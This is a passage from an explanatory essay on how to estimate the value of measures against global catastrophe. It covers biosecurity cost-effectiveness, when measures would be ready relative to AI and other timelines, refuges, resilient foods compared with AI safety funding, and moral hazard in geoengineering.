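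The estimate also depends on how the question is worded. Governments may be most likely to require a safeguard when the danger has become obvious. A forecaster asked for the risk "if governments require screening" may therefore reasonably give a high figure, even if screening works well. A question meant to measure the effect of screening has to specify that everything else stays the same.

Forecasts of catastrophe often differ by far more than the effects people want to measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades, which it attributes to Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, with experts' estimates for an AI-related catastrophe of 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The periods differ, but extinction is the narrower outcome, so one would expect it to be less likely.

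Researchers can rarely check such forecasts, but they can sometimes check forecasts of an intermediate step. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compared predictions with the results of Active Site's mid-2025 randomised trial of whether access to AI models improved people's laboratory skills. The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts in biosecurity or virology. This is a reason to include generalists on a panel, though predicting a laboratory trial is easier than predicting an epidemic.

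Most participants slightly lowered their forecasts of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 after learning the results, and the range of answers narrowed. They had also seen each other's forecasts, so some of the narrowing may have come from copying. They predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement in skills, an outbreak would be twice as likely. If they are right, a safeguard that prevented the whole improvement would only halve the risk.

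In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing weekly forecasts of catastrophic risk by a group of AI models. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) includes forecasts that assume faster or slower AI progress, and the institute hopes to use such questions to study the effects of policies. The best models are now nearly as accurate as superforecasters on a standard forecasting test, but accuracy on questions with known answers is weak evidence of accuracy about catastrophes that have never happened. The models may also share errors, since they learn from much of the same text.

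### Assuming the answer

The estimate for biosecurity against extinction is weakly grounded. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) considered bringing human and animal health systems everywhere up to minimum international standards, at an estimated cost of about $250 billion over a century. The World Bank had estimated that such improvements would prevent at least 20% of pandemics, and they assumed the same 20% reduction in deaths from bioterrorism and biological warfare. They assumed only a 1% reduction in extinction risk, because anyone trying to cause extinction would probably design a disease to overcome medical countermeasures.

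Their formula is

cost per life-year = C ÷ (N × L × s)

where C is the cost, N is the expected number of events in a century, L is the number of life-years lost in each, and s is the share of the risk that the spending removes (they called it R). For extinction they set L at 10^16, on roughly the same assumptions about humanity's future as Matheny's. They estimated N in three ways:

- The first was an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford. The median participant gave a 0.05% chance that a natural pandemic would cause extinction by 2100, and a 2% chance that an engineered one would.
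- The second began with the risk of a pandemic from research on dangerous pathogens, which they put at 0.016% to 0.8% a year. They then assumed that 1 in 10,000 such pandemics would be an existential catastrophe, a figure they admitted was "somewhat arbitrary".
- The third extrapolated from past attacks and wars. In the data on chemical and biological terrorism, the probability that an attack kills more than x people is roughly x^−0.5. For 5 billion deaths this gives 0.0014%. With one attack a year, and a 10% chance that so many deaths lead to extinction, the annual risk is 0.00014%. A similar calculation for biological warfare gave about a third of that.

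In the survey, N for engineered pandemics is 0.02, so the expected loss is 0.02 × 10^16 = 200 trillion life-years. Removing 1% of this saves 2 trillion life-years, and $250 billion divided by 2 trillion is $0.125 per life-year.

If s were 0.1% instead, the same money would save a tenth as many life-years, so each would cost ten times as much. The table shows the published results at 1% and what they would be at two other values.

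| Source of N | N per century | Cost per life-year, s = 0.1% | s = 1% (published) | s = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.0005 to 0.02 | $1.25–$50 | $0.125–$5 | $0.006–$0.25 |
| Laboratory research | 0.0000016 to 0.00008 | $310–$16,000 | $31–$1,600 | $1.55–$80 |
| Past attacks and wars | 0.00005 to 0.00014 | $180–$500 | $18–$50 | $0.90–$2.50 |

The published results range from $0.125 to $1,600, a factor of more than 12,000. All of this spread comes from N, because Millett and Snyder-Beattie used 1% throughout. The true uncertainty is wider, since they had no data for the 1% either. They chose 1% because pathogens might be designed to defeat medicine, but that reason doesn't apply to the $5 estimate, which uses the survey's figure for natural pandemics. If the World Bank's 20% applied to natural pandemics, that estimate would fall to 25 cents.

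Whether the assumption is good enough depends on the decision. Millett and Snyder-Beattie asked whether preventing extinction is a better use of biosecurity money than preventing smaller attacks. By their estimates, the cheapest way to save a life-year from smaller attacks costs about $250,000. Even with their lowest N, s could fall from 1% to about 0.006% before preventing extinction became the more expensive option. So their conclusion could hold despite a very large error in s, if one accepts their count of future lives.

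But the 1% figure is not good enough for choosing between biosecurity and asteroid defence. Using past attacks and wars for N, biosecurity costs $18 to $50 per life-year, so Matheny's asteroid defence system looks better at $2.50. (Millett and Snyder-Beattie gave the system's price as $1 billion, but Matheny's result requires $20 billion.) If s were 20%, biosecurity would cost $0.90 to $2.50 and would match or beat asteroid defence. The ranking could also change if asteroid deflection worked 5% of the time instead of 50%. A funder comparing the two would be relying on guesses about both deflection and health systems.

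### First attempts and adversaries

Engineers normally learn how reliable a system is from its failures, but a measure against extinction may have to work the first time it is needed. A single successful test is weak evidence, since a design that fails nine times in ten would pass one test in ten. To show with 95% confidence that a design fails less than 1% of the time, engineers would need about 300 successes in a row (0.99^300 is roughly 5%). A test may also leave out the conditions that matter most. For example, a crew's year in a refuge would provide little evidence about whether they could rebuild a society afterwards.

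A second attempt raises the chance of success, but often by less than it seems. The Aerospace Corporation's *Planetary Defense*, which draws on a 2017 exercise with a hypothetical asteroid, found that a typical threat might allow more than one launch. If each mission has a 50% chance of success and the missions fail independently, the chance that at least one of two succeeds is 75%. But suppose there is a 30% chance of a design flaw that would make every mission fail. A mission with a 50% chance overall then has a 71% chance if there is no flaw. If the missions are otherwise independent, the chance that at least one of two succeeds is only 64%, and no number of identical missions can raise it above 70%. A second mission of a different design would therefore be worth more than a copy of the first.

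The chance of a second attempt also depends on decisions made years earlier. The Aerospace Corporation noted that no country keeps a rocket on alert for a rapid deflection mission. Launching early leaves more time to try again after a failure, but an early mission is more likely to target an asteroid that would have missed Earth anyway. The probability of success therefore depends partly on how early governments will pay for a mission that may prove unnecessary.

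Unlike an asteroid, an attacker can adapt to avoid a defence. Suppose that suppliers who handle 90% of orders for synthetic DNA screen their customers, and that screening always works. If an attacker places an order at random, screening stops the attack 90% of the time. If the attacker knows which suppliers don't screen and orders from one of them, screening never stops the attack. If half of all attackers know this and the rest order at random, the success probability is 45%. Records of past attacks can't establish this probability, because those attackers faced different defences. Screening may also deter some people who expect to be caught, so it may prevent more attacks than it blocks.

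Analysts can use a red team, a group that tries to defeat the measure as an attacker would. Millett and Snyder-Beattie suggested this as one way to study biological risks. The team may find a weakness that no average of past cases would show, but if it fails, the measure has only withstood that team, with the time and money it had. Outsiders need details of the test to check the estimate, but those details may help an attacker. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes a similar problem in a 2022 forecasting tournament, whose organisers kept one question about biological risk out of the main event because of information hazards.

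## Whether a measure will be ready in time

Timeliness, t, is the share of the baseline risk that occurs while a measure is in place. Estimating it takes a timetable for the project and one for the danger. Funders can usually ask an engineer for the project's timetable. The danger's timetable is often a guess, and it can affect the result more than anything the project's managers do.

### A constant hazard

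If the hazard rate is h in every year, the chance that no catastrophe has happened by year T is e^(−hT), which for small h is almost equal to (1 − h)^T. Suppose a measure is ready in year T and the funder looks ahead as far as year H. The probability that the catastrophe comes between those years is e^(−hT) − e^(−hH), and the probability that it comes at any time before H is 1 − e^(−hH). Timeliness is the first divided by the second:

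t = (e^(−hT) − e^(−hH)) ÷ (1 − e^(−hH))

A 20% risk over a century corresponds to a rate of about 0.22% a year. At that rate, humanity has a 93.5% chance of reaching year 30 and an 80% chance of reaching year 100. If the measure takes 30 years to complete, 13.5 of the 20 percentage points of risk fall after it is ready, so t is about 0.68. This is slightly less than 0.70, the share of the century the measure covers, because a catastrophe can strike in a late year only if none has struck before.

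### When the danger comes early or late

Few hazards are this steady. *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, a post on the EA Forum, contrasts asteroids, whose risk is spread roughly evenly over time, with climate change, which is likely to have moderate effects soon but could have large ones later. A new weapon might instead be most dangerous at first, before anyone has learned to control it.

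The table shows t for three timetables, each with a total risk of 20% over the century. In the "early" case, 16 of the 20 percentage points fall in the first 20 years, and in the "late" case, 16 fall in the last 20 years. The hazard is constant within each period.

| Measure ready in year | Constant hazard | Early danger | Late danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.97 |
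| 20 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| 30 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.87 |

A measure that takes 30 years loses three-quarters of its value if most of the danger comes early in the century rather than staying constant, even though the total risk is the same. An estimate of total risk this century is therefore not enough to judge a slow project.

The invented comparison of an international authority and a refuge used a t of 0.4 for the authority and 0.9 for the refuge. Under a constant hazard, the authority starts work after about 57 years and the refuge opens after about 9. If the danger comes early and these dates stay the same, t falls to 0.11 for the authority and 0.62 for the refuge. The refuge then lowers the risk by 0.30 points instead of 0.43. The authority raises it by 0.75 points instead of lowering it by 0.77, because the delay shrinks its benefit but not its harms.

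The timetable also determines how much to pay for speed. Finishing in year 9 instead of year 10 adds 0.01 to t if the hazard is constant and 0.04 if the danger is early. (David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after a catastrophe, has estimated what a year's earlier preparation is worth.)

### Uncertain completion dates

Projects run late, and some depend on a political opening that may come next year or never. The simplest way to model this is to give completion a rate of its own. Suppose that in each year an unfinished measure has a chance k of being ready, and that the catastrophe has a chance h of happening. When one of the two finally happens, the chance that it is completion is k ÷ (k + h). Over an unlimited horizon a constant hazard makes the catastrophe certain if nobody acts, so the baseline risk is 100% and

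t = k ÷ (k + h)

If completion takes 30 years on average, k is about 3.3% a year. With a hazard of 0.22%, t is 0.94. This is much higher than 0.68, but nearly all of the difference comes from counting the danger after year 100. Over the first 100 years alone, the same project, with its uncertain completion date, has a t of 0.70.

At a hazard of 5% a year, uncertainty about the completion date matters more. Over an unlimited horizon, t is 0.40 for the uncertain project but only 0.22 for one that is certain to take exactly 30 years. The difference arises because a constant completion rate gives the uncertain project a 28% chance of being ready within ten years. A constant rate might be reasonable for a treaty, but a 30-year construction project won't be finished in three years. For construction projects, it is safer to list the plausible completion dates and average t over them.

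When a project's completion date is uncertain, t has to be averaged over the possible dates. If a project is equally likely to take 10 years or 30 and the danger comes early, the project's t is the average of 0.58 and 0.17, or about 0.38. Using the average date of 20 years would give 0.20 and undervalue the project by almost half. If the hazard is constant, both methods give 0.78.

### Simple versions and advanced ones

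A funder can often choose between a simple version soon and a better one later. The most detailed example is Turchin and Green, in *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe*, published in 2017. Its figures for the eight stages, which Turchin and Green called preliminary, cover a wider range of prices and dates than Turchin's later summary:

| Stage | Price | Earliest date | Time independent of the surface |
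|---|---|---|---|
| Military submarines as they are | $0 | Now | 3–4 months |
| The same submarines with a second mission as refuges | $1–100 million | 2020 | 4 months |
| One old submarine rebuilt as a refuge | about $1 billion | 2025 | 6 months |
| A new submarine designed as a refuge | $2 billion | 2030 | 2 years or more |
| A very large "ark" | $20 billion | 2040 | 10–100 years |
| A fleet of about ten refuges | $100 billion | 2040 | 2 years or more |
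| The fleet, with a port island for each vessel | $200 billion | 2040–2050 | 50 years |
| Future high-technology submarines | not given | After 2050 | Hundreds of years |

The first stage costs nothing, but it doesn't reduce the baseline risk because the baseline already accounts for it. Beckstead (2015) made a similar point about refuges in general: government shelters, submarine crews and isolated peoples already provide some of the protection that new refuges would. The second stage would add women to the crews, along with seeds, books, survival equipment and instructions for what to do after a catastrophe. Turchin and Green thought this could create 20 to 60 refuges within a few years.

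For the third stage they favoured the American Ohio class. Removing its missiles would make room for 1,416 tonnes of supplies, enough to keep a crew of 155 for five years at 5 kilograms per person per day. That is also about as long as they thought a submarine could last without an overhaul in port. But the Ohio submarines were not due to start retiring until 2029, so a conversion in 2025 would have needed a different vessel.

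Turchin and Green recommended the early stages and advised against the later ones as too expensive and too remote. A new refuge would take 10 to 30 years to plan, fund and build, and in that time new technologies would create risks it was not designed for. A refuge that is obsolete when it opens has a t of zero.

Counting from 2017, the rebuilt submarine would be ready in 8 years and the ark in 23. If both then last out the century and the hazard is constant, t is 0.91 for the submarine and 0.75 for the ark, so the ark removes as much risk if it is 1.2 times as likely to work. If the danger is early, the figures are 0.66 and 0.19, and the ark has to be about three and a half times as likely to work. That is quite possible after a catastrophe that leaves the surface contaminated for decades, when six months of independence might save nobody. But the ark costs 20 times as much, so to match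 the submarine per dollar it would have to be 24 times as likely to work in the first case and about 70 times in the second. (Turchin and Green also mentioned a price of up to $100 billion for the ark, which would multiply both figures by five.)

The head start that Turchin saw in simple measures counts only until they become obsolete. If that happens in year X, the formula becomes

t = (e^(−hT) − e^(−hX)) ÷ (1 − e^(−hH))

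Suppose a simple refuge opens in year 5 and is obsolete by year 30, and an advanced one opens in year 30 and lasts to the end of the century. If the hazard is constant, t is 0.27 for the simple refuge and 0.68 for the advanced one. If the danger comes early, t is 0.61 for the simple refuge and 0.17 for the advanced one. A funder who does not know which timetable is right could build the simple refuge now and decide about the advanced one once the early danger has appeared or passed.

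### When to do the work

Starting earlier usually raises t, but it can also mean working on the wrong thing. Toby Ord's 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* calls this problem nearsightedness, because the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help. Someone might spend a decade making self-improving AI safer and then learn that another risk was larger, that regulation would have helped more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done immediately was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

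Other kinds of work are worth more early on. Changing course helps more the sooner it happens. Training people or improving an organisation brings benefits in every remaining year, and a movement can grow exponentially if its recruits recruit others. Ord suggested that an hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to be done in sequence, so adding people at the end cannot make up for a late start, though he was less sure how much this mattered.

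Ord concluded that people should spend the next decade mostly on setting direction and building capacity, and leave most of the direct research for later. This advice depended on when the danger would arrive, and he was relying on a survey of AI experts that suggested most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. An organisation that plans to spend ten years growing will have done little direct research if the danger arrives in year eight.

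Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* for doing more direct work early. If nobody knows how hard a problem is, even to within a factor of a hundred, each doubling of total effort adds about the same chance of solving it. One more researcher-year therefore adds about ten times as much chance of success after 100 researcher-years as after 1,000. People will have done less work by the time an early danger arrives than by the time a late one does, so extra work on the early danger achieves more. Ord found this persuasive enough to add a note to his essay saying the effect could be large.

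Cotton-Barratt compared work for a world in which human-level AI arrives within 20 years with work for a world in which it arrives in the 50 years after that. The value of the first relative to the second is the product of three ratios, for which he collected estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The medians were:

- probability of early arrival ÷ probability of late arrival: 0.22
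- relevance of today's work to the early case ÷ its relevance to the late case: 1.5
- total resources spent by the time of late arrival ÷ total spent by the time of early arrival: 10

The product is 3.3, so work for the early case was about three times as valuable even though that case was much less likely. This model assumes that work done now has no effect on how much others do later. In a second model, Cotton-Barratt instead assumed that adding 1% to all past work also adds 1% to all future work. The growth effect is then larger for whichever case has received less work so far. His colleagues' median estimate was that the late case had received three times as much work as the early one. This gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which slightly favours the late case.

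He expected the truth to lie between the two models. The inputs rest on few estimates, eight for the first ratio and five for each of the others, and these vary widely. The estimates for total resources ran from 1.4 to 30. If that input is set to 1.4 and the other medians are unchanged, the first model gives 0.46 instead of 3.3, which favours the late case. The estimates therefore support only the weaker conclusion that neither kind of work is hundreds of times better than the other.

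Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* addresses the same question for money and argues that funders should probably spend more now. It estimates that funding in effective altruism, the movement behind much of this work, grew by about 37% a year from 2015 to 2021. Cotton-Barratt's argument depends on growth on that scale, which would leave work on a late danger much better funded than work on an early one.

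### A ten-year project aimed at AI risk

Forecasts of AI progress now differ so much that the choice of forecast can determine whether a slow project is worth starting. For example, an international inspectorate for AI companies might be started in October 2026 and be ready ten years later. If we assume for simplicity that the whole danger arrives with one milestone in AI capability, then t is the probability that the milestone comes after the inspectorate is ready, given that it comes at all.

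Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. The institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that does at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional at the 90th percentile, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median forecasts put a 25% chance on its happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The project would be ready well before 2039, so its t is above 0.75. (The 20% chance that AGI does not arrive lowers the baseline risk and leaves t alone.)

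AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expects much faster progress. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would sooner lay off its human software engineers than stop using it. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. In August the group reported that its forecasts had moved slightly earlier. A third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. All the August forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically possible, with no government slowing it down.

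An Automated Coder is more an early warning than the danger itself. The group's later milestone is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord's March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines* divides Kokotajlo's forecast for this milestone by American presidential term: 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. The third of those terms ends in January 2037, so a ten-year project has a t of about 0.24. It would be somewhat lower now, because in April Kokotajlo moved his forecast to earlier dates.

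Ord's median estimate for the arrival of AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress, is 2038. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. The table compares the ten-year project with a five-year one.

| Forecast | Milestone | t, five-year project | t, ten-year project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | above 0.75 | above 0.75 |
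| Ord | Transformative AI | about 0.8 | just over 0.5 |
| Kokotajlo, March 2026 | AI equal to top experts | 0.37 to 0.72 | about 0.24 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder, at full speed | 0.2 to 0.4 | below 0.2 |

Most of the gap between the institute's panel and Kokotajlo seems to come from disagreement about how fast AI will improve. The definitions do not explain it, because his milestone is harder in most respects, requiring AI to match the best experts and not just the 90th percentile, yet he expects it sooner. The panel's question does add a limit on cost and a wait for most panellists to agree, which might account for a few years. The assumption of full speed accounts for some of the difference in the August figures.

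Some evidence suggests that the panel underestimates the pace of AI progress, at least in the short run. Its experts expected the best AI model at the end of 2026 to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability, on a benchmark run by the research organisation METR. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model that reached 3.1 hours. This is only one benchmark, and it is weak evidence about the other occupations that the panel's definition covers.

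The faster forecasts are extrapolations. AI Futures Project gives most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is now 2, that the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. If uplift today is only 1.04, roughly his lower bound, it arrives about two years later. If the doubling time is a year, it arrives in late 2030. So a ten-year project would finish after the Automated Coder arrives even if some of these inputs are badly wrong, as long as the growth stays exponential. The doubling time is based partly on surveys of Anthropic's employees, who, as the group acknowledges, probably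 overestimate how much AI helps them.

Even the panel's slower forecast changes one of Cotton-Barratt's results. His second model favours work for early arrival once early arrival is more than a third as likely as late arrival. The median expert gives a 25% chance of arrival by 2039, which is already enough to make early arrival a third as likely, and the 20-year window for early arrival adds the years to 2046. If the other estimates from 2015 still hold, which is doubtful after a decade of growth in the field, both models now favour work for early arrival.

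A funder who cannot choose between the forecasts has to average them, giving more weight to the more dangerous futures. In the earlier example, the baseline risk was three times as high if AI progress was fast. With t at 0.25 in the fast case and 0.75 in the slow one, the weighted average is 0.375, whereas the unweighted average is 0.5. Postponing the danger would raise t for every unfinished project, which is one argument for delaying a technology.

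A project with a low t can still be worth doing. Ord used to think there was no time to write another book about existential risk, since a book takes about five years to have an effect. He now thinks there is a one in five chance that transformative AI will come first, which leaves the book with 80% of its value. A ten-year project with a t of 0.5 has to be twice as good to match one that is ready at once, but he points out that people's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guesses that when the best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

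## Opportunity cost: other uses of the money and effects on other measures

Ord's remark about careers, that people's best option is often several times better than their second best, also applies to money. A measure can lower the risk of catastrophe and still be a poor choice, because the same money would have lowered it further elsewhere. A measure can also make other measures less effective. This effect would remain even if the measure were free, so it needs a separate estimate.

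### What the money would otherwise buy

To charge a measure for the money it uses, multiply its cost by the risk reduction that the best alternative would buy per dollar, and subtract the product:

value = net risk reduction − cost × best alternative's reduction per dollar

Suppose a funder is considering spending $5 billion on a food stockpile that would lower the risk by 0.3 percentage points. The best alternative is the hypothetical refuge from the earlier example, which would lower the risk by 0.43 points for the same price, or 0.086 points per billion. The stockpile's value, net of this opportunity cost, is 0.3 − 5 × 0.086 = −0.13 points. The value is negative because the stockpile would lower the risk by less than the refuge would.

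The calculation is harder for the $50 billion international authority because the refuge's rate does not hold for ten refuges. Suppose that each further billion after the first refuge buys 0.01 points. The alternative is then worth 0.43 + 45 × 0.01 = 0.88 points, and the authority, at 0.77, narrowly fails. If each further billion buys only 0.007 points, the authority narrowly passes.

The alternative also has to be something the funder would actually do. If a government would otherwise spend the money on roads, funding the prevention measure gives up the roads but almost no risk reduction.

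### Preparing for disaster or working on AI safety

Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, used research on AGI safety as the alternative. They chose it because people who study existential risk generally consider AI the greatest one, and because it attracts more of that community's money than any other. (Strictly, the alternative should be whatever makes best use of the next dollar, which need not be the largest existing programme.)

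An extreme solar storm, high-altitude nuclear explosions or a coordinated cyberattack could disable electricity worldwide, and most industry with it. Stored food would last a few months. The proposed preparations are backup radios, tested instructions for getting water and farming without machines, and government plans for moving people to where the food is. About $5 million would buy ten shortwave stations that can transmit across oceans and 4,000 receivers, enough to put 80% of the world's population within a day's journey of a receiver without motor transport.

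The study has two models. Model 1 uses mostly Denkenberger's inputs and a poll of the audience at an effective altruism conference in 2018, and Model 2 uses Sandberg's inputs. The models are independent only in that their inputs come from different sources, since they have almost the same structure and share one estimate for AI safety. The table gives the mean inputs for a global loss of industry.

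| Input | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability per year | 0.3% | 0.09% |
| Share of humanity's future potential lost if it happens | 16% | 7% |
| Share of that loss the preparation prevents | 40% | 3% |
| Years the preparation stays effective | 25 | 20 |
| Cost | $30 million | $50 million |

Multiplying the first four rows gives the share of the future's expected value that the preparation saves. This is 0.48% in Model 1 and 0.0038% in Model 2. Dividing by cost makes Model 1's figure about 210 times Model 2's. Both models also count smaller disasters that disable a tenth of industry, which matter much more in Model 1. With these included, Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that Model 1's mean is roughly 300 times Model 2's (about 2.5 orders of magnitude).

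The biggest disagreement is over how much the preparation would help, with estimates of 40% and 3%. The 40% comes from the conference audience, who answered after a presentation on the subject. They also chose from broad ranges, so the researchers recorded every answer between 10% and 100% as 30%.

*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) makes the same comparison for foods that need little sunlight, such as mushrooms, seaweed and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. These could feed people after a nuclear war whose smoke blocked the sun for years. The paper again uses two models, one with inputs from Denkenberger and a survey of researchers and one with inputs from Sandberg.

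This time the means are similar, but only because large differences offset each other. The survey respondents thought a full-scale nuclear war would destroy 42% of humanity's potential, while Sandberg thought 7%. But Sandberg expected the preparation to cost about half as much and to last about 75 years instead of 20.

The next table gives the ratio of the preparation's mean cost-effectiveness to that of AI safety. The figures in brackets are the probabilities, according to the models, that the preparation is the better use of money.

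| Money spent on preparation | Industry, Model 1 | Industry, Model 2 | Food, survey | Food, Sandberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next dollar at the time | 5,000 (over 99%) | 20 (99%) | 400 (98%) | 100 (99%) |
| Average over the programme | 100 (95%) | 0.2 (76%) | 20 (92%) | 10 (97%) |
| Last dollar of the programme | 20 (88%) | 0.05 (50%) | 6 (84%) | 4 (93%) |

In the second column, the average dollar has a 76% chance of doing more good than a dollar spent on AI safety, but its expected effect is only a fifth as large because the estimate for AI safety includes a small chance of a very large benefit. The researchers thought confidence figures like the 76% were more robust than the ratios of expected effects. But a funder who wants to maximise expected utility should still use the ratio, which favours AI safety in this column.

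The high figures in the first row depend on assuming logarithmic returns, meaning that the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the total already spent. People had spent less than $100,000 on preparing for a loss of industry, so the next dollar looked 50 to 70 times as valuable as the average one. On the same assumption, Model 2's ratio falls from 20 to 1 once total spending reaches about $2 million, while Model 1's ratio falls from 5,000 to 1 at about $500 million. Both ratios are therefore above 1 for the first $2 million, but only Model 1's stays above 1 from there to about $500 million. Some of the first $2 million could fund research into whether the preparation prevents 40% of the loss or 3%.

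The studies also estimate the value of being prepared a year earlier, which is roughly the annual probability of the disaster multiplied by the loss it would cause and the share of that loss that preparation prevents. For loss of industry, the mean is 0.07% of humanity's long-term value in Model 1 and 0.00017% in Model 2. For resilient foods, it is 0.2% with the survey and 0.008% with Sandberg's inputs. All four figures are reasons to start soon, but the first two differ by a factor of about 400, so they are little help in deciding how much to pay for speed.

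Denkenberger is affiliated with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit that promotes this kind of preparation and had done nearly all the work on it. ALLFED also ran the food survey. It approached 32 researchers, and four of the eight who replied were ALLFED affiliates. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledged that these respondents would probably overstate the benefits and understate the uncertainty. Two of the four authors have also published on AI safety. Sandberg's inputs, which are a partial check, still favour resilient foods but support only a small programme for loss of industry.

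Sandberg's inputs also suggest that AI safety was the wrong alternative to compare that programme with. In the 2021 study's models with his inputs, preparing for a loss of industry is about a tenth as cost-effective as resilient foods, so a funder who trusts those inputs should spend on resilient foods first.

### Whether the AI safety benchmark still holds

The estimate for AI safety rests on a few guesses. In the food study's version, the mean inputs are a field of 500 safety researchers by the time AGI arrives, a cost of $6 million per researcher's career, and a 3% cut in AI risk if the field did twice as much work. Each of the 500 extra researchers would therefore remove an average of 3% ÷ 500 = 0.006% of the risk, and the first would remove about 1.4 times that average. Each recruit also adds 2.3 people to the eventual field, including the recruit.

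The study's inputs imply an AI risk of a little over 5%. With that risk, one more researcher lowers existential risk by about 0.001 percentage points, and $1 billion lowers it by about 0.17 points. The 3% figure is the weakest part of this estimate, and the study gives a range of 0.1% to 10% for it.

This price applies to money added to an expected total of $3 billion. If returns are logarithmic, another $5 billion would buy about 0.5 points, slightly more than the 0.43 points from the hypothetical refuge.

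Funding has since grown quickly. In 2022 Denkenberger and colleagues put spending on AI safety at about $10 million a year. According to *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, Coefficient Giving was on course to more than double its 2025 AI safety grants. Longview Philanthropy, a donor adviser, reported that the total it had directed to AI risk rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million by June 2026. PierreChuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, cites an estimate that philanthropists could spend $37–100 billion a year on all causes, including AI safety. A total of $3 billion by the time AGI arrives now looks low unless AGI arrives very soon.

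As AI safety receives more money, each additional dollar spent on it does less good, which favours spending on preparation instead. Higher estimates of AI risk favour AI safety, and so do shorter timelines to AGI. Denkenberger and colleagues noted that AGI would cut short the benefits of resilient foods, because it would either destroy humanity or provide better ways to survive.

Suppose total AI safety spending reaches $30 billion instead of $3 billion, AI risk is 20% instead of 5%, and AGI arrives in ten years. The higher spending multiplies preparation's ratio by 10, and the higher risk divides it by 4. AGI's arrival in ten years halves the ratio in Model 2 for loss of industry, where preparation would otherwise last 20 years. Together, the three changes raise the average ratio in that model only slightly, from 0.2 to 0.25. In Sandberg's food model, where preparation would otherwise last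 75 years, they lower the ratio from 10 to about 3.

Other plausible inputs would not cancel out as closely, and a grant made two years before AGI pays for two years of research rather than a career's worth. The old ratios are therefore no longer a reliable estimate of the price of AI safety, and it is unclear whether they are too high or too low.

Some money for preparation would not come out of AI safety's budget. Resilient foods would also help if a volcanic eruption or a regional nuclear war cut harvests by a tenth, and an earlier study estimated that preparing for such shortfalls would cost $0.20 to $400 per expected life saved. Denkenberger and colleagues argued that this could justify paying for the work from humanitarian aid, which is about $30 billion a year. The work would then have to be compared with other uses of that aid rather than with AI safety.

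### Measures that weaken other measures

A lasting ban on rockets or life-support systems would almost certainly block space settlement, Turchin's example of a conflict between measures. The added risk, o, would then equal whatever risk settlement would have removed. That may be very little this century, because Turchin expected a Mars colony to be fragile and to protect against few dangers. Over a thousand years it could be much more. (Slowing a technology also postpones its benefits, which is a separate cost.)

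In his other example, geoengineering, the worry is moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care to avoid a loss. Geoengineering doesn't physically prevent anyone from cutting emissions, but voters or politicians may do less to cut them if they think that reflecting sunlight back into space could cool the planet.

*Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, 2024) tested this on 2,284 Americans. One group read about reflecting sunlight, another about ordinary ways to limit climate change, and a third about racism. Everyone also read about abortion and gene editing, to hide the experiment's purpose. Participants could then give money they had earned in the experiment to climate charities, click on links to petitions, and say whether they supported a carbon tax and planned to reduce their own emissions. Reading about sunlight reflection had no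 significant effect on any of these, and further tests indicated that any effect was too small to matter.

Earlier results were mixed. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo describe one American study in which reading about geoengineering reduced support for cutting emissions, and another in which it increased support for a carbon tax. A German study found that it made people more willing to invest in cuts. *Presenting Balanced Geoengineering Information Has Little Effect on Mitigation Engagement* (2022) reports a much larger experiment, with about 340,000 people on Facebook. Messages about geoengineering mostly made them neither more nor less likely to support an environmental charity than ordinary climate messages did. *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support* (Antoan, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) also found no fall in average support for emission cuts, though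 different groups could have shifted in opposite directions without changing the average.

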